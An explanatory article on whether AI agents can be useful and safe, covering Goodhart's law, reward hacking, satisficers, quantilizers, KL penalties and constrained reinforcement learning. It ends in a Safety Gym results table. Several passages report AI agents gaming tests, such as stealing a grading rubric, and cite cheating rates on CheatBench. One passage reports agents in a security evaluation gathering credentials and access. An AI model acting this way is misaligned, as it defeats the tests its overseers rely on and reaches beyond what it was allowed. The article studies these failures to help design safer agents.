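# Can a Learning Agent Be Both Useful and Safe? Limited Optimisers and Supervised Narrow Agents

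## Why a useful agent can be unsafe

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. A chess program acts only on a board, but software that repairs code, books travel or runs a building's heating can affect more of the world. An agent is useful because it finds ways to reach the outcome its designers asked for, including ways they would not have thought of. Some of those ways do harm that nobody foresaw or told the agent to avoid. Researchers have proposed several kinds of limited agent that might keep most of the usefulness without the harm, but they disagree about whether any would succeed.

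The usual definition of intelligence in this field describes much the same ability. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) takes it from earlier work by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not require the goals to be good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, an agent does not acquire better goals just by becoming more capable. Everitt and colleagues add that when two agents of very different ability have conflicting goals, the more capable one will typically achieve its own.

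### Learning from a score

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the boiler on below 19 degrees. A modern AI agent's policy is stored in billions of numerical settings in a neural network, and no one writes it by hand. The agent learns it by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Developers set up a reward, a number that records how well an attempt went, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. A program learning a board game this way might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, play itself many thousands of times, and find moves that no teacher showed it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress from models that answer questions to agents that carry out long tasks with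 tools.

A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action it expects to score highest on its goal. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses the example of painting one car pink. A mild optimiser stops once it has painted the car, but a maximiser whose score rises with every pink car continues until it runs out of cars and material to make more. Real agents are far from perfect maximisers, but reinforcement learning pushes them in that direction because training keeps whatever raises the reward.

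### When the score and the aim come apart

The reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) traces proxies to objectives that designers write by hand and to estimates of human preference that a system infers from feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent. Either can go wrong in ordinary ways. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton suppose that good answers tend to be long because informative answers do. A scoring model may then learn to score longer answers higher, and an agent trained against it will produce longer answers that are no better.

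Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real aim when an agent optimises the proxy hard. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The common version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

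*Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four ways this can happen, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished the year before. In the "regressional" form, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get some tall players who are not very good. The answer-length case is "causal" because length and quality share a cause, so adding length adds no quality. In the "extremal" form, optimisation reaches options so unusual that the old correlation no longer holds. In the "adversarial" form, the agent manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues left this last form out of their 2022 results because the models they studied were too weak for it. It is no longer safe to assume that models are too weak. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude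 Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one coding test, with elaborate methods for stealing the grading rubric.

The damage done by Goodhart's law depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the effect is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, very large errors are more common than very large values of G. M and G then become negatively correlated among the top values of M, so a higher score there tends to mean a worse result. Designers who test an agent only in the ordinary range of scores would not see this.

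Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy by means the designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known boat-racing agent that learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. CheatBench, a set of tests in which Phan and colleagues plant opportunities to cheat, has more recent cases. In one, an agent receives a photograph and must give the photographer's latitude and longitude. The instructions describe a tournament in which players work from visual clues and geographic knowledge, but the image's metadata points to a file that contains the coordinates. It counts as cheating if the agent tries to read or use the file, but not if it only notices the pointer.

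Some agents cheat with little encouragement. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when agents had no teammate's work to copy, 33% cheated.

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any goal. An agent that files tax returns and one that designs bridges would both get more done with more computing power, and neither can work while switched off. Everitt and colleagues list self-improvement, self-preservation and acquiring resources as the usual examples, but they allow for exceptions where other agents are watching and reacting. For years the argument was mostly theoretical. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, some of its agents in a security evaluation stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access, credentials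 and information that might be useful to the group.

### Three sources of danger

A useful agent can be unsafe because its proxy is wrong, because it optimises the proxy too much, or because its range of skills and actions is too wide. Most proposals for safer agents address only one of these problems.

A wrong proxy is a fault in the score, and it exists before any agent finds it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* similarly defines reward hacking as the existence of a situation and action for which the proxy reward is far above the true reward. The obvious remedy is a better score, though a perfect one is hard to achieve. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) summarises the first formal standard, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is "unhackable" only if raising its expected value can never lower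 the expected value of the true reward.

Too much optimisation is a different fault. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a definition of reward hacking from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. They start from a reference policy, some ordinary way of behaving, and assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a new policy, optimised for the proxy, earns less true reward than the reference policy did, or J(π, R_true) < J(π_ref, R_true), where J is the average reward a policy collects. So the proxy may have been a fair guide at first, until the agent moved too far from the behaviour for which it was reliable. Phan and colleagues cite measurements by Alexander Pan and co-workers in four domains, where stronger optimisation could raise the proxy while performance on the intended objective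 fell. The remedy for this fault is to optimise less or to stay near familiar behaviour.

Harm arises only when a flawed proxy is combined with strong optimisation. If the proxy were perfect, no amount of optimisation would cause harm, and an agent that optimises a poor proxy only weakly may never find the bad option.

The range of an agent's skills and permitted actions determines what the other two can lead to. A heating controller that can only open and close valves cannot falsify the meter readings, even if that would raise its score. Phan and colleagues provide some evidence for this. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are older and less able to act independently, found the planted clues less often than newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they cheated less. But they also cheated less often after finding a clue, so their more limited abilities explain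 only part of the difference. The older and newer models were also trained differently, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of that training.

### What "useful and safe" could mean

Any agent design can be measured on both usefulness and safety. Usefulness is how well, how cheaply and how widely an agent does the work people want done. Safety is how rarely and how mildly it causes harm that its designers did not intend. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports figures for both. In about a year, the share of a set of freelance jobs that top agents completed acceptably rose from 2.5% to around a fifth. Cheating rates on CheatBench ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

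People disagree about whether making an agent more useful also makes it safer. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes the researcher Rohin Shah's optimistic view that people who understand how a system works will build systems that are more useful and also do what they want. The post argues that this holds for bridges, but that a powerful optimiser may exploit whatever flaws its builders leave. It compares this to a prison where guards start watching the inmates at work in one office block. The inmates will work better there, but they will start their tunnel from another block. A commenter replies that, since security against a strong adversary is so difficult, it would be better never to create one, an idea that underlies much of the case for limited agents.

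Current figures suggest that neither measure reliably rises or falls with the other. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both in reports from November 2026. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash from the same tracker. The rate depends heavily on the test, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but 11% on CheatBench. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score only shows that an agent passed up the opportunities they planted. These figures also cover only cheating, which is one of many kinds of harm.

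"Both useful and safe" is ambiguous. On the strictest reading, the safe agent does everything an unlimited agent does, equally well and at the same cost. A looser reading allows the safe agent to perform worse, cost more or take longer (many writers call this the alignment tax), provided the people who rely on it think the added safety is worth it. A hospital might accept a much slower agent than an advertising firm would.

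On a competitive reading, the safe agent must be useful enough that people who could build or buy an unlimited one do not feel forced to. This can fail even if every individual owner finds the agent's limits acceptable, because a 20% handicap that hardly matters to a water utility could ruin a trading firm. The comments under Arbital's entry contain an early argument about this. One participant argued that an agent which needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision would operate "at an incredible disadvantage" for little gain in safety. Another thought such an agent would be much easier to build safely and saw no computational disadvantage. They were partly discussing different things, since the first was concerned with the need for human attention and the second with computing power.

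### A thousand plans

An agent might have to choose among 1,000 plans for cutting a building's energy bill. Each plan's proxy score is its predicted saving, and the scores are spaced evenly from 0 to 100, about a tenth of a point apart. The top-scoring plan does serious hidden harm, while the other 999 are harmless. For example, the top plan might turn the hot-water tank down so far that Legionella bacteria can grow in it, which saves a lot of energy but makes people ill weeks later. The score covers only the bill, so the agent can't tell from it that the top plan is harmful.

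A maximiser picks the harmful plan every time. An agent that chooses at random picks it once in 1,000 times, but its average score is 50, half the maximiser's.

All three sources of danger are present in this example. The proxy leaves out health, the maximiser picks the top plan on the list, and someone gave the agent control of the hot water. A designer could address any of them. The example makes caution look more effective than it might be in practice, because only one plan is harmful and a random choice will nearly always miss it. A real list might contain many harmful plans, clustered near the top.

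There are four competing views on how to make a useful agent safe. The first is that the agent should optimise less hard, either as a satisficer, which accepts any plan above a set threshold, or as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better plans. The second is that it should be allowed to optimise, but within set limits, such as a penalty for changing more of the world than the task needs. The third is that a supervisor should split the job among narrow sub-agents, each confined to one kind of work, and check what they do. The fourth is that the supervising system should have no goals and should only estimate risks and block what looks too dangerous.

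They disagree about how much the limits reduce an agent's usefulness, whether limits that hold for today's agents will hold when optimisation gets stronger, and whether a system of narrow agents stays narrow. On the last point, Everitt and colleagues noted in 2018 that a collection of specialised tools might come to have the properties of an agent even though none of its parts did.

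## The view that an agent should optimise less hard

The basic case for agents that optimise less hard is that most of the benefit of a capable agent comes from good plans, while most of the danger comes from extreme ones. On the list of 1,000 energy plans, moving from a random plan to a typical one in the top tenth raises the score from 50 to 95. Choosing the very best plan instead adds only five more points, but it also introduces Legionella.

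Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, apply this reasoning to the boat-racing agent that circled instead of finishing the course. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect that an agent willing to give up about a fifth of its score could choose from a large range of winning strategies. But agents that look for good strategies rather than the best ones will probably find fewer extraordinary ones, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges that this reduces the benefits of very capable systems as well as the risks.

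Some people hold a stronger version of the view. *Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction*, which describes a research project called SatisfIA, expresses doubt that anyone can write down a goal that would be safe to maximise. People have long failed to agree on universal values, and there may be no universal moral truths to agree on. Even a well-defined goal might be too complicated to compute, or it might be too hard to check that an agent follows it. If this is right, designers have to change how the agent pursues its current proxy goal rather than wait for a better one.

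### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people settle for an option that is good enough. A house buyer with a list of requirements may take the first house that meets them all and stop looking. A satisficer likewise stops searching once it finds an option that meets its threshold.

If the threshold on the list of energy plans is 90, exactly 100 plans pass, and the agent's search method determines which of them it chooses. An agent that checks the plans from worst to best stops at a harmless one that scores just over 90, while an agent that checks them from best to worst stops immediately at the harmful plan. The most effective search methods are optimisers. *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* raises this objection to satisficing, since an agent told to score at least some amount can still maximise.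 It could even build a separate maximiser to do the job.

Uncertainty makes this worse. Nobody knows exactly how much a plan will save, so a designer may ask the agent to make its chance of reaching 90 as high as possible. The agent is then maximising again, and might turn down the hot water to be 99.9% sure of reaching the target when it was already 99% sure.

### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works with the SatisfIA group on agents that aim for a target, which they call an aspiration, instead of a maximum. The agent keeps track of one or more quantities, such as the apples in a kitchen or the money it has spent, and does not assume that more of any of them is better. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) defines an aspiration as a set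 of acceptable values for the expected totals of these quantities, meaning the totals averaged over everything that might happen. For example, an aspiration could be to buy ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each.

*Aspiration-based designs 2* gives the example of an agent that should bring home 2.5 apples on average from a shopping trip. The agent can walk to the market, which always succeeds, take public transport, which arrives before closing time two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The agent first calculates the range of averages each choice allows, which is 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport and 0 for staying at home. The range for public transport includes 2.5, so the agent can take it. If it arrives in time, it raises its target to 3.75 to make up for the trips that fail, and buys three apples with probability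 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. The average over all trips is then 2/3 × 3.75, or 2.5. The post proves that this procedure always meets the target exactly, provided the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

However, an agent can reach the right average by choosing between extremes. The same post describes an agent that has to return the Earth's temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that give the right average temperature. On the list of energy plans, an agent could meet an average target of 90 by choosing the top plan, which is the harmful one, 90% of the time and the worst plan otherwise.

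The group's algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions. Many different policies can meet the same target, so Dima and colleagues add safety criteria, such as how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it malfunctioned and how far its behaviour departs from a default policy learned from people. They advise against simply minimising any of these measures, since that would be hard optimisation in another form. Instead, the algorithm chooses actions at random, giving higher odds to those that look safer on these measures.

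If the target is 85 to 95 and the agent must choose a single plan within that range, it can't choose the harmful plan. But this works only because the harmful plan has the highest score, above the target range. If a harmful plan scored 90, the agent could choose it.

*Aspiration-based designs 1* also requires programmers to write a decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world. It rules out a single neural network that learns the whole policy, which is what most current agents are built around. Dima and colleagues prove their results for finite environments where the agent knows the probabilities and can never return to an earlier state. They report that early experiments with a learning version look viable, but only for a single quantity.

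### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. Like a satisficer, a quantilizer settles for a good action, but it has a definite rule for choosing one.

The designer starts with a base policy, a trusted way of behaving that assigns a probability to every possible action. MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by their proxy score and keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. When q is 1, the agent imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximiser that can only take actions the base policy might have taken.

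The safety guarantee follows from a property that Carey proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). If D(a) is the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The actions the agent keeps have a total probability of q under the base policy, so it must multiply their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. It gives all other actions a probability of zero. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy.

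Suppose that c(a) is the harm an action does, and that it is never negative. The expected harm is the sum of each action's harm times its probability, so

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's, which is ten times at q = 0.1 and a hundred times at q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what harm c measures, whether that is Legionella, a stock-market crash or something nobody has thought of. But c must be non-negative. If a base policy does hidden good that offsets its hidden harm, a quantilizer might lose the good and multiply the harm.

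Taylor also proved that no other method with the same cap on harm gets a higher proxy score. If an agent may not make any action more than 1/q times as likely, it does best by raising the highest-scoring action to its limit, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A commenter on *Explained simply: quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, because it applies when designers can specify a safe policy but know almost nothing about the possible harm.

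For the 1,000 energy plans, the base policy can be an even choice among all of them.

| q | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the base policy) | 50 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 10% |
| 0.001 (takes the top plan) | 100 | 100% |

The first reduction in q is worthwhile, since it gains 45 points and adds less than one percentage point of risk. The next gains under five points and adds nine percentage points of risk. Supporters of limited optimisation expect this pattern. The trade-off would look much worse if harmful plans were common near the top. If 50 of the best 100 plans were harmful, an agent with q = 0.1 would do harm half the time. The guarantee would still hold, because the base policy would already do harm 5% of the time, but it would offer little protection.

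An agent can get a similar result without ranking every possible action if it draws N candidates from the base policy and takes the highest-scoring one. An action can be chosen only if it is among the candidates, so its probability of being chosen is at most N times its probability under the base policy, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. With ten candidates from the list, the chance of harm is again about 1% and the average score is about 91.

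### Rare good plans

The cap applies to every action, including very good ones. Suppose one plan on the list is harmless and worth 1,000 points, and the other 999 are worth nothing. A maximiser always picks the good plan, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it 1% of the time and scores 10 points on average. Lowering q to 0.01 raises the chance of picking it to 10%, but if the top-ranked plan were harmful, the chance of picking that plan would also rise to 10%.

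Quantilizing uses no information about which rare plans are good and which are bad, so it suppresses both equally. A designer who wants the agent to find the one brilliant plan in a million must allow it to make some plan a million times more likely, and that plan could be catastrophic.

How serious this is depends on the task. A quantilizer can do well at cutting an energy bill or booking a trip, because these tasks have many good solutions, but finding a mathematical proof or a new drug may have very few. MIRI gives the example of an agent meant to cure cancer. Quantilizing makes the agent less likely to cut cancer rates by increasing some other fatal illness, because a human would be very unlikely to do that and so the base policy gives it a tiny probability. But the base policy also gives a tiny probability to writing down a cure, since a human is very unlikely to do that either.

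### Drawing once or drawing at every step

The guarantee so far covers a single choice, but most agents make hundreds, and it can get much weaker as choices accumulate. If a quantilizer makes a fresh draw at each of n steps, each action can be up to 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so a particular sequence of n actions can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. For q = 0.1, that factor is 1,000 over three steps and ten billion over ten.

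Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and a human would take each with probability 1 in 100. The human causes the disaster once in a million attempts. If all three actions have high proxy scores, a quantilizer that draws at every step with q = 0.1 may take each of them 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, a thousand times as often as the human. The increase stays at a factor of 1/q, here 10, only when the harm from each step doesn't depend on the agent's earlier actions. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

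A designer could keep the overall factor at ten over ten steps by increasing q to about 0.79 (0.1^(1/10)) at each step. The agent would then discard only about the worst fifth of the options each time and would not be much better than the base policy.

The agent can instead draw once from policies that each cover every situation it may meet, and then follow the chosen policy to the end. The bound stays at 1/q however long the task lasts, and the chance of the three-step disaster is at most ten in a million. But the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, and *Aspiration-based designs 1* describes simple quantilizing over all of them as intractable.

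Everitt and colleagues add that picking at random from high-scoring policies may not help, even if an agent could do it. Suppose a faulty sensor gives maximum reward in one place, and there are many routes to and from it. Most high-scoring policies may pass through that place, so a random pick only selects a different route to the same false reward.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Modern RLHF also rewards the model for staying close to its base policy, as noted in the comment on *Explained simply: quantilizers*. The base policy is usually the model before this stage of training.

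The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually shortened to KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy puts more of its probability on actions that were rare under the old one. The agent then maximises

E[U(a)] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where E[U(a)] is its average proxy score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a simple form. Each action's probability is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(U(a)/β), so a higher score makes an action exponentially more likely.

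A quantilizer also has a fixed KL divergence from its base policy. Every action it might take is 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so the divergence is ln(1/q), or about 2.3 at q = 0.1. But KL divergence is an average over actions, while a quantilizer's cap applies to each action separately. An agent with a divergence of 2.3 on the list of energy plans can still choose the harmful plan 43% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer, if it spreads the rest of its choices evenly.

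The difference is small when the scores rise gradually. With β = 3.7, an agent with a KL penalty also has a divergence of 2.3 on the original list. It scores about 96 on average and chooses the harmful plan 2.7% of the time. But if the harmful plan scores 150 because it exploits a large error in the proxy, and β stays the same, the agent will choose it almost every time. The deduction for always choosing one plan out of 1,000 is β × ln 1,000, or about 25 points, and the plan's higher score more than makes up for it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 still chooses the harmful plan only 1% of the time.

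Carey raises a similar objection to methods that choose one action to maximise a weighted sum of the proxy score and the similarity to human demonstrations. If actions are continuous, the base policy gives each one zero probability, so there is no bound on the hidden harm the chosen action might do. A KL penalty is still much easier to add to ordinary training, and how it performs under strong optimisation is an empirical question.

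### When quantilizing is the right choice

Carey treats the true value of an action as the sum of its proxy score and a hidden part that the designers left out. The agent also has human demonstrations, and the average loss from the hidden part across these demonstrations is at most some number k. This bound assumes that a good teacher may forget to mention something but will not keep getting it wrong in practice.

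The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be. If it may be very bad but is never very good, the proxy mostly overestimates, and a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Taylor's example of an agent that trades shares to make money and might cause a market crash fits this case fairly well. If the hidden part can be very good but the possible loss is limited, either maximising or imitating people gives the best guarantee. If it can be extremely good or extremely bad, only imitation has any guarantee. This last case may be the most realistic for an agent with a broad task, because its actions can have large indirect effects, good or bad.

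Even in the favourable case, the designer has to choose q. When the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's true value is, by Carey's bound, at least its average proxy score minus k/q. On the list of energy plans, the average proxy score is about 100 − 50q. Suppose the harmful plan does 10,000 points of damage and the base policy picks it once in 1,000 times, so k is 10. The best choice is then q = 0.45, which guarantees about 55 points. At q = 0.1, the expected harm is 100 points and the guaranteed value falls to −5.

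If the damage were only 1,000 points, the best q would be about 0.14, with a guarantee of 86. If it were 100,000, the agent should imitate the base policy instead of quantilizing. So the guarantee holds for any harm, but choosing a good q requires a fair idea of how large the harm could be, which designers who worry about unforeseen disasters are unlikely to have.

### Experiments with quantilizing agents

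Everitt and colleagues studied a simplified quantilizer that has no human base policy. It explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random where the observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there. They proved a bound on its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent given the true reward function from the start. If the observed reward is false in a fraction x of states, the long-run average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √x)². When x is 0.1%, this is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound assumes that states with high true rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state.

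They then tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares. One square appeared to give a reward of 1 but its true reward was 0, while one, two or four others had a true reward of 0.9. An agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, got stuck on the false square. With four good squares, its observed reward was 0.92 and its true reward was 0.009. The quantilizer with δ = 0.8 had almost the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77.

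These averages combine runs that tend to go either very well or very badly, depending on luck, because the quantilizer picks one square and mostly stays there. With four good squares and one false one, an even draw would average 0.72, which is close to the result. With a single good square, an even draw would average 0.45, but the quantilizer got 0.38 at δ = 0.2 and only 0.05 at δ = 0.8. The theory recommends δ = 0.8 for a grid of this size, but it assumes many good squares, and this grid had only one.

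Other kinds of randomness did not help as much. An agent that chose actions at random but favoured those with higher estimated rewards got a true reward of only 0.03 to 0.11. Everitt and colleagues explain this with an example where one action leads to a good state and many lead to a false one. Choosing at random among the actions nearly always leads to the false state, while choosing at random between the two states picks the good one half the time.

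Carey's experiments used human demonstrations and harder tasks. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line, but the proxy was its distance to the right. In another, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy was how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. For each task, the quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

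The agents that maximised the proxy did badly on all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat them every time. But a network that imitated all the demonstrations also avoided these failures, and it did somewhat better than the quantilizers at driving and pinball. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilizing outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the maximisers but not of imitation.

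The theory gives quantilizers a guarantee in only one of the three tasks, pinball. Carey points out that the networks only approximate a true quantilizer and learn from a sample of the base policy. A small q also leaves little to learn from, since the best 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. These tests show that quantilizing can prevent crude reward hacking, but they are weak evidence that it is worth the extra effort when plain imitation is available.

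They also leave open how to build a quantilizer for more general work. *Quantilization*, an online reference entry last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, someone who favours a different kind of cautious agent says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Taking the best of N candidates is one partial answer, but it needs more computation as N grows, and for a long task the designer must still choose between drawing once and drawing at every step.

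### Where a trusted base policy comes from

A quantilizer's guarantee limits its expected harm to a multiple of the base policy's, so the guarantee is only as good as the base policy. Researchers usually suggest human behaviour as the base policy. People rarely cause disasters in ordinary work, and their habits reflect many things that designers forget to include in a score. For example, a heating engineer would not turn a hot-water tank down to a dangerous temperature, even if told only to reduce the bill.

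Nobody has a complete list of human actions with their probabilities, so in practice the base policy has to be a model trained on examples. The rare actions matter most and are the hardest to check. If 10,000 demonstrations contain no disaster, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could multiply that rate by 100, to 3%, which is far too high for a harm that a company could tolerate only once in a million tasks.

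Human behaviour can also be a poor guide when the agent's position differs from a person's. An action that is safe for someone who handles one account may be dangerous for software that handles a million. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when actions ordinary under the base policy tend to have very high or very low value, because an action can then be ordinary without being safe.

A language model that has learned to predict human text, but has had no reinforcement learning, is probably the closest existing thing to a general base policy. It is flawed because people write about fraud and sabotage as well as honest work, and it is much less able to carry out long tasks than current agents. A designer could use one of those agents as the base policy instead, but it would be hard to call that policy trusted. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, so with that model as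 the base policy and q = 0.1, the upper limit on the rate of cheating would be 110%, which does not restrict cheating.

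## The view that an agent should optimise within set limits

A designer who knows what makes a plan dangerous can do better than a quantilizer, which suppresses rare good plans along with rare bad ones. On the list of 1,000 energy plans, a rule that the hot-water tank must stay at 60 degrees or above removes the harmful plan. The agent can then optimise fully over the other 999 and choose the best, which scores 99.9, compared with the quantilizer's average of 95 at q = 0.1.

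Such limits can apply to what the agent does, how much it changes, or how far ahead it plans. Setting any of them requires someone to know something in advance. For example, a designer who had never heard of Legionella would not have written the rule about the tank.

### Constraints and their price

A constrained decision problem gives the agent a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for doing anything unsafe. The cost might be 1 for every moment a robot touches something fragile and 0 otherwise. The agent then has to

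maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the total reward that policy π collects on average, J_c(π) is its average total cost, and d is a budget that the designer sets.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue against deducting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event, because nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. It is easier to set a budget for unsafe events and let the training procedure find the penalty.

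The usual way to find it is with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price for each unit of cost. The agent maximises

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

and the training procedure adjusts λ as the agent learns. It raises the price while the agent is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, while the agent is under.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route through a crowded hall, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, or a slow route with a reward of 4 and no cost. Its average cost must not exceed 25. The fast route earns 6 more, so if each unit of cost carries a penalty, the robot prefers the fast route when the penalty is below 6/50, or 0.12, and the slow route when it is above. The best policy within the limit takes each route half the time, for an average reward of 7, and requires a penalty of exactly 0.12, at which the robot values both routes equally. During learning, the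 penalty tends to overshoot and swing back. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes several later methods that add terms to damp these swings.

### Average limits and absolute limits

The robot in this example keeps to its budget and still drives through the crowd on half its trips. Wagner and colleagues accept an average limit for things like battery use or wear, where some cost is tolerable. For collisions with people they want an absolute limit, under which the probability that the agent ever incurs a cost is zero:

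P(c(s_t) > 0 at any time t) = 0.

Here c(s_t) is the cost of the agent's situation at time t. The robot must then always take the slow route, which earns 4.

A limit on the average can also allow a very unsafe run. If runs last 1,000 steps and the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per run, an agent can meet it with 39 perfect runs followed by one in which every step is unsafe. Ray and colleagues mention intermediate kinds of limit that would prevent this. A designer can cap the probability that a run has more than a set number of unsafe steps, or cap the average number of unsafe steps in the worst few per cent of runs. Other limits apply separately in every situation the agent might meet.

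In principle, a designer can impose an absolute limit with existing methods by setting d to 0, since costs are never negative and an agent with an average cost of zero never incurs any. But Wagner and colleagues report that these methods do badly at this. With Lagrange multipliers, the agent tends to be either unsafe or so cautious that it hardly does the task, depending on the settings.

### Safety Gym and its successors

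In 2019 Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing constrained agents. It has three robots (a simple one that turns and moves, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) and three tasks (reaching a place, pressing a button and pushing a box). Each combination of robot and task has two levels of danger, which makes 18 environments. The hazards include fragile vases, forbidden areas and moving objects called gremlins, and the layout changes every time so that an agent can't memorise a route. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps.

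The results below are averages over all 18 environments, relative to an agent with no limit that used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. TRPO is a similar method, and CPO is a version of TRPO that recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update.

| Method | Reward | Cost above budget | Rate of unsafe steps over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
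| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

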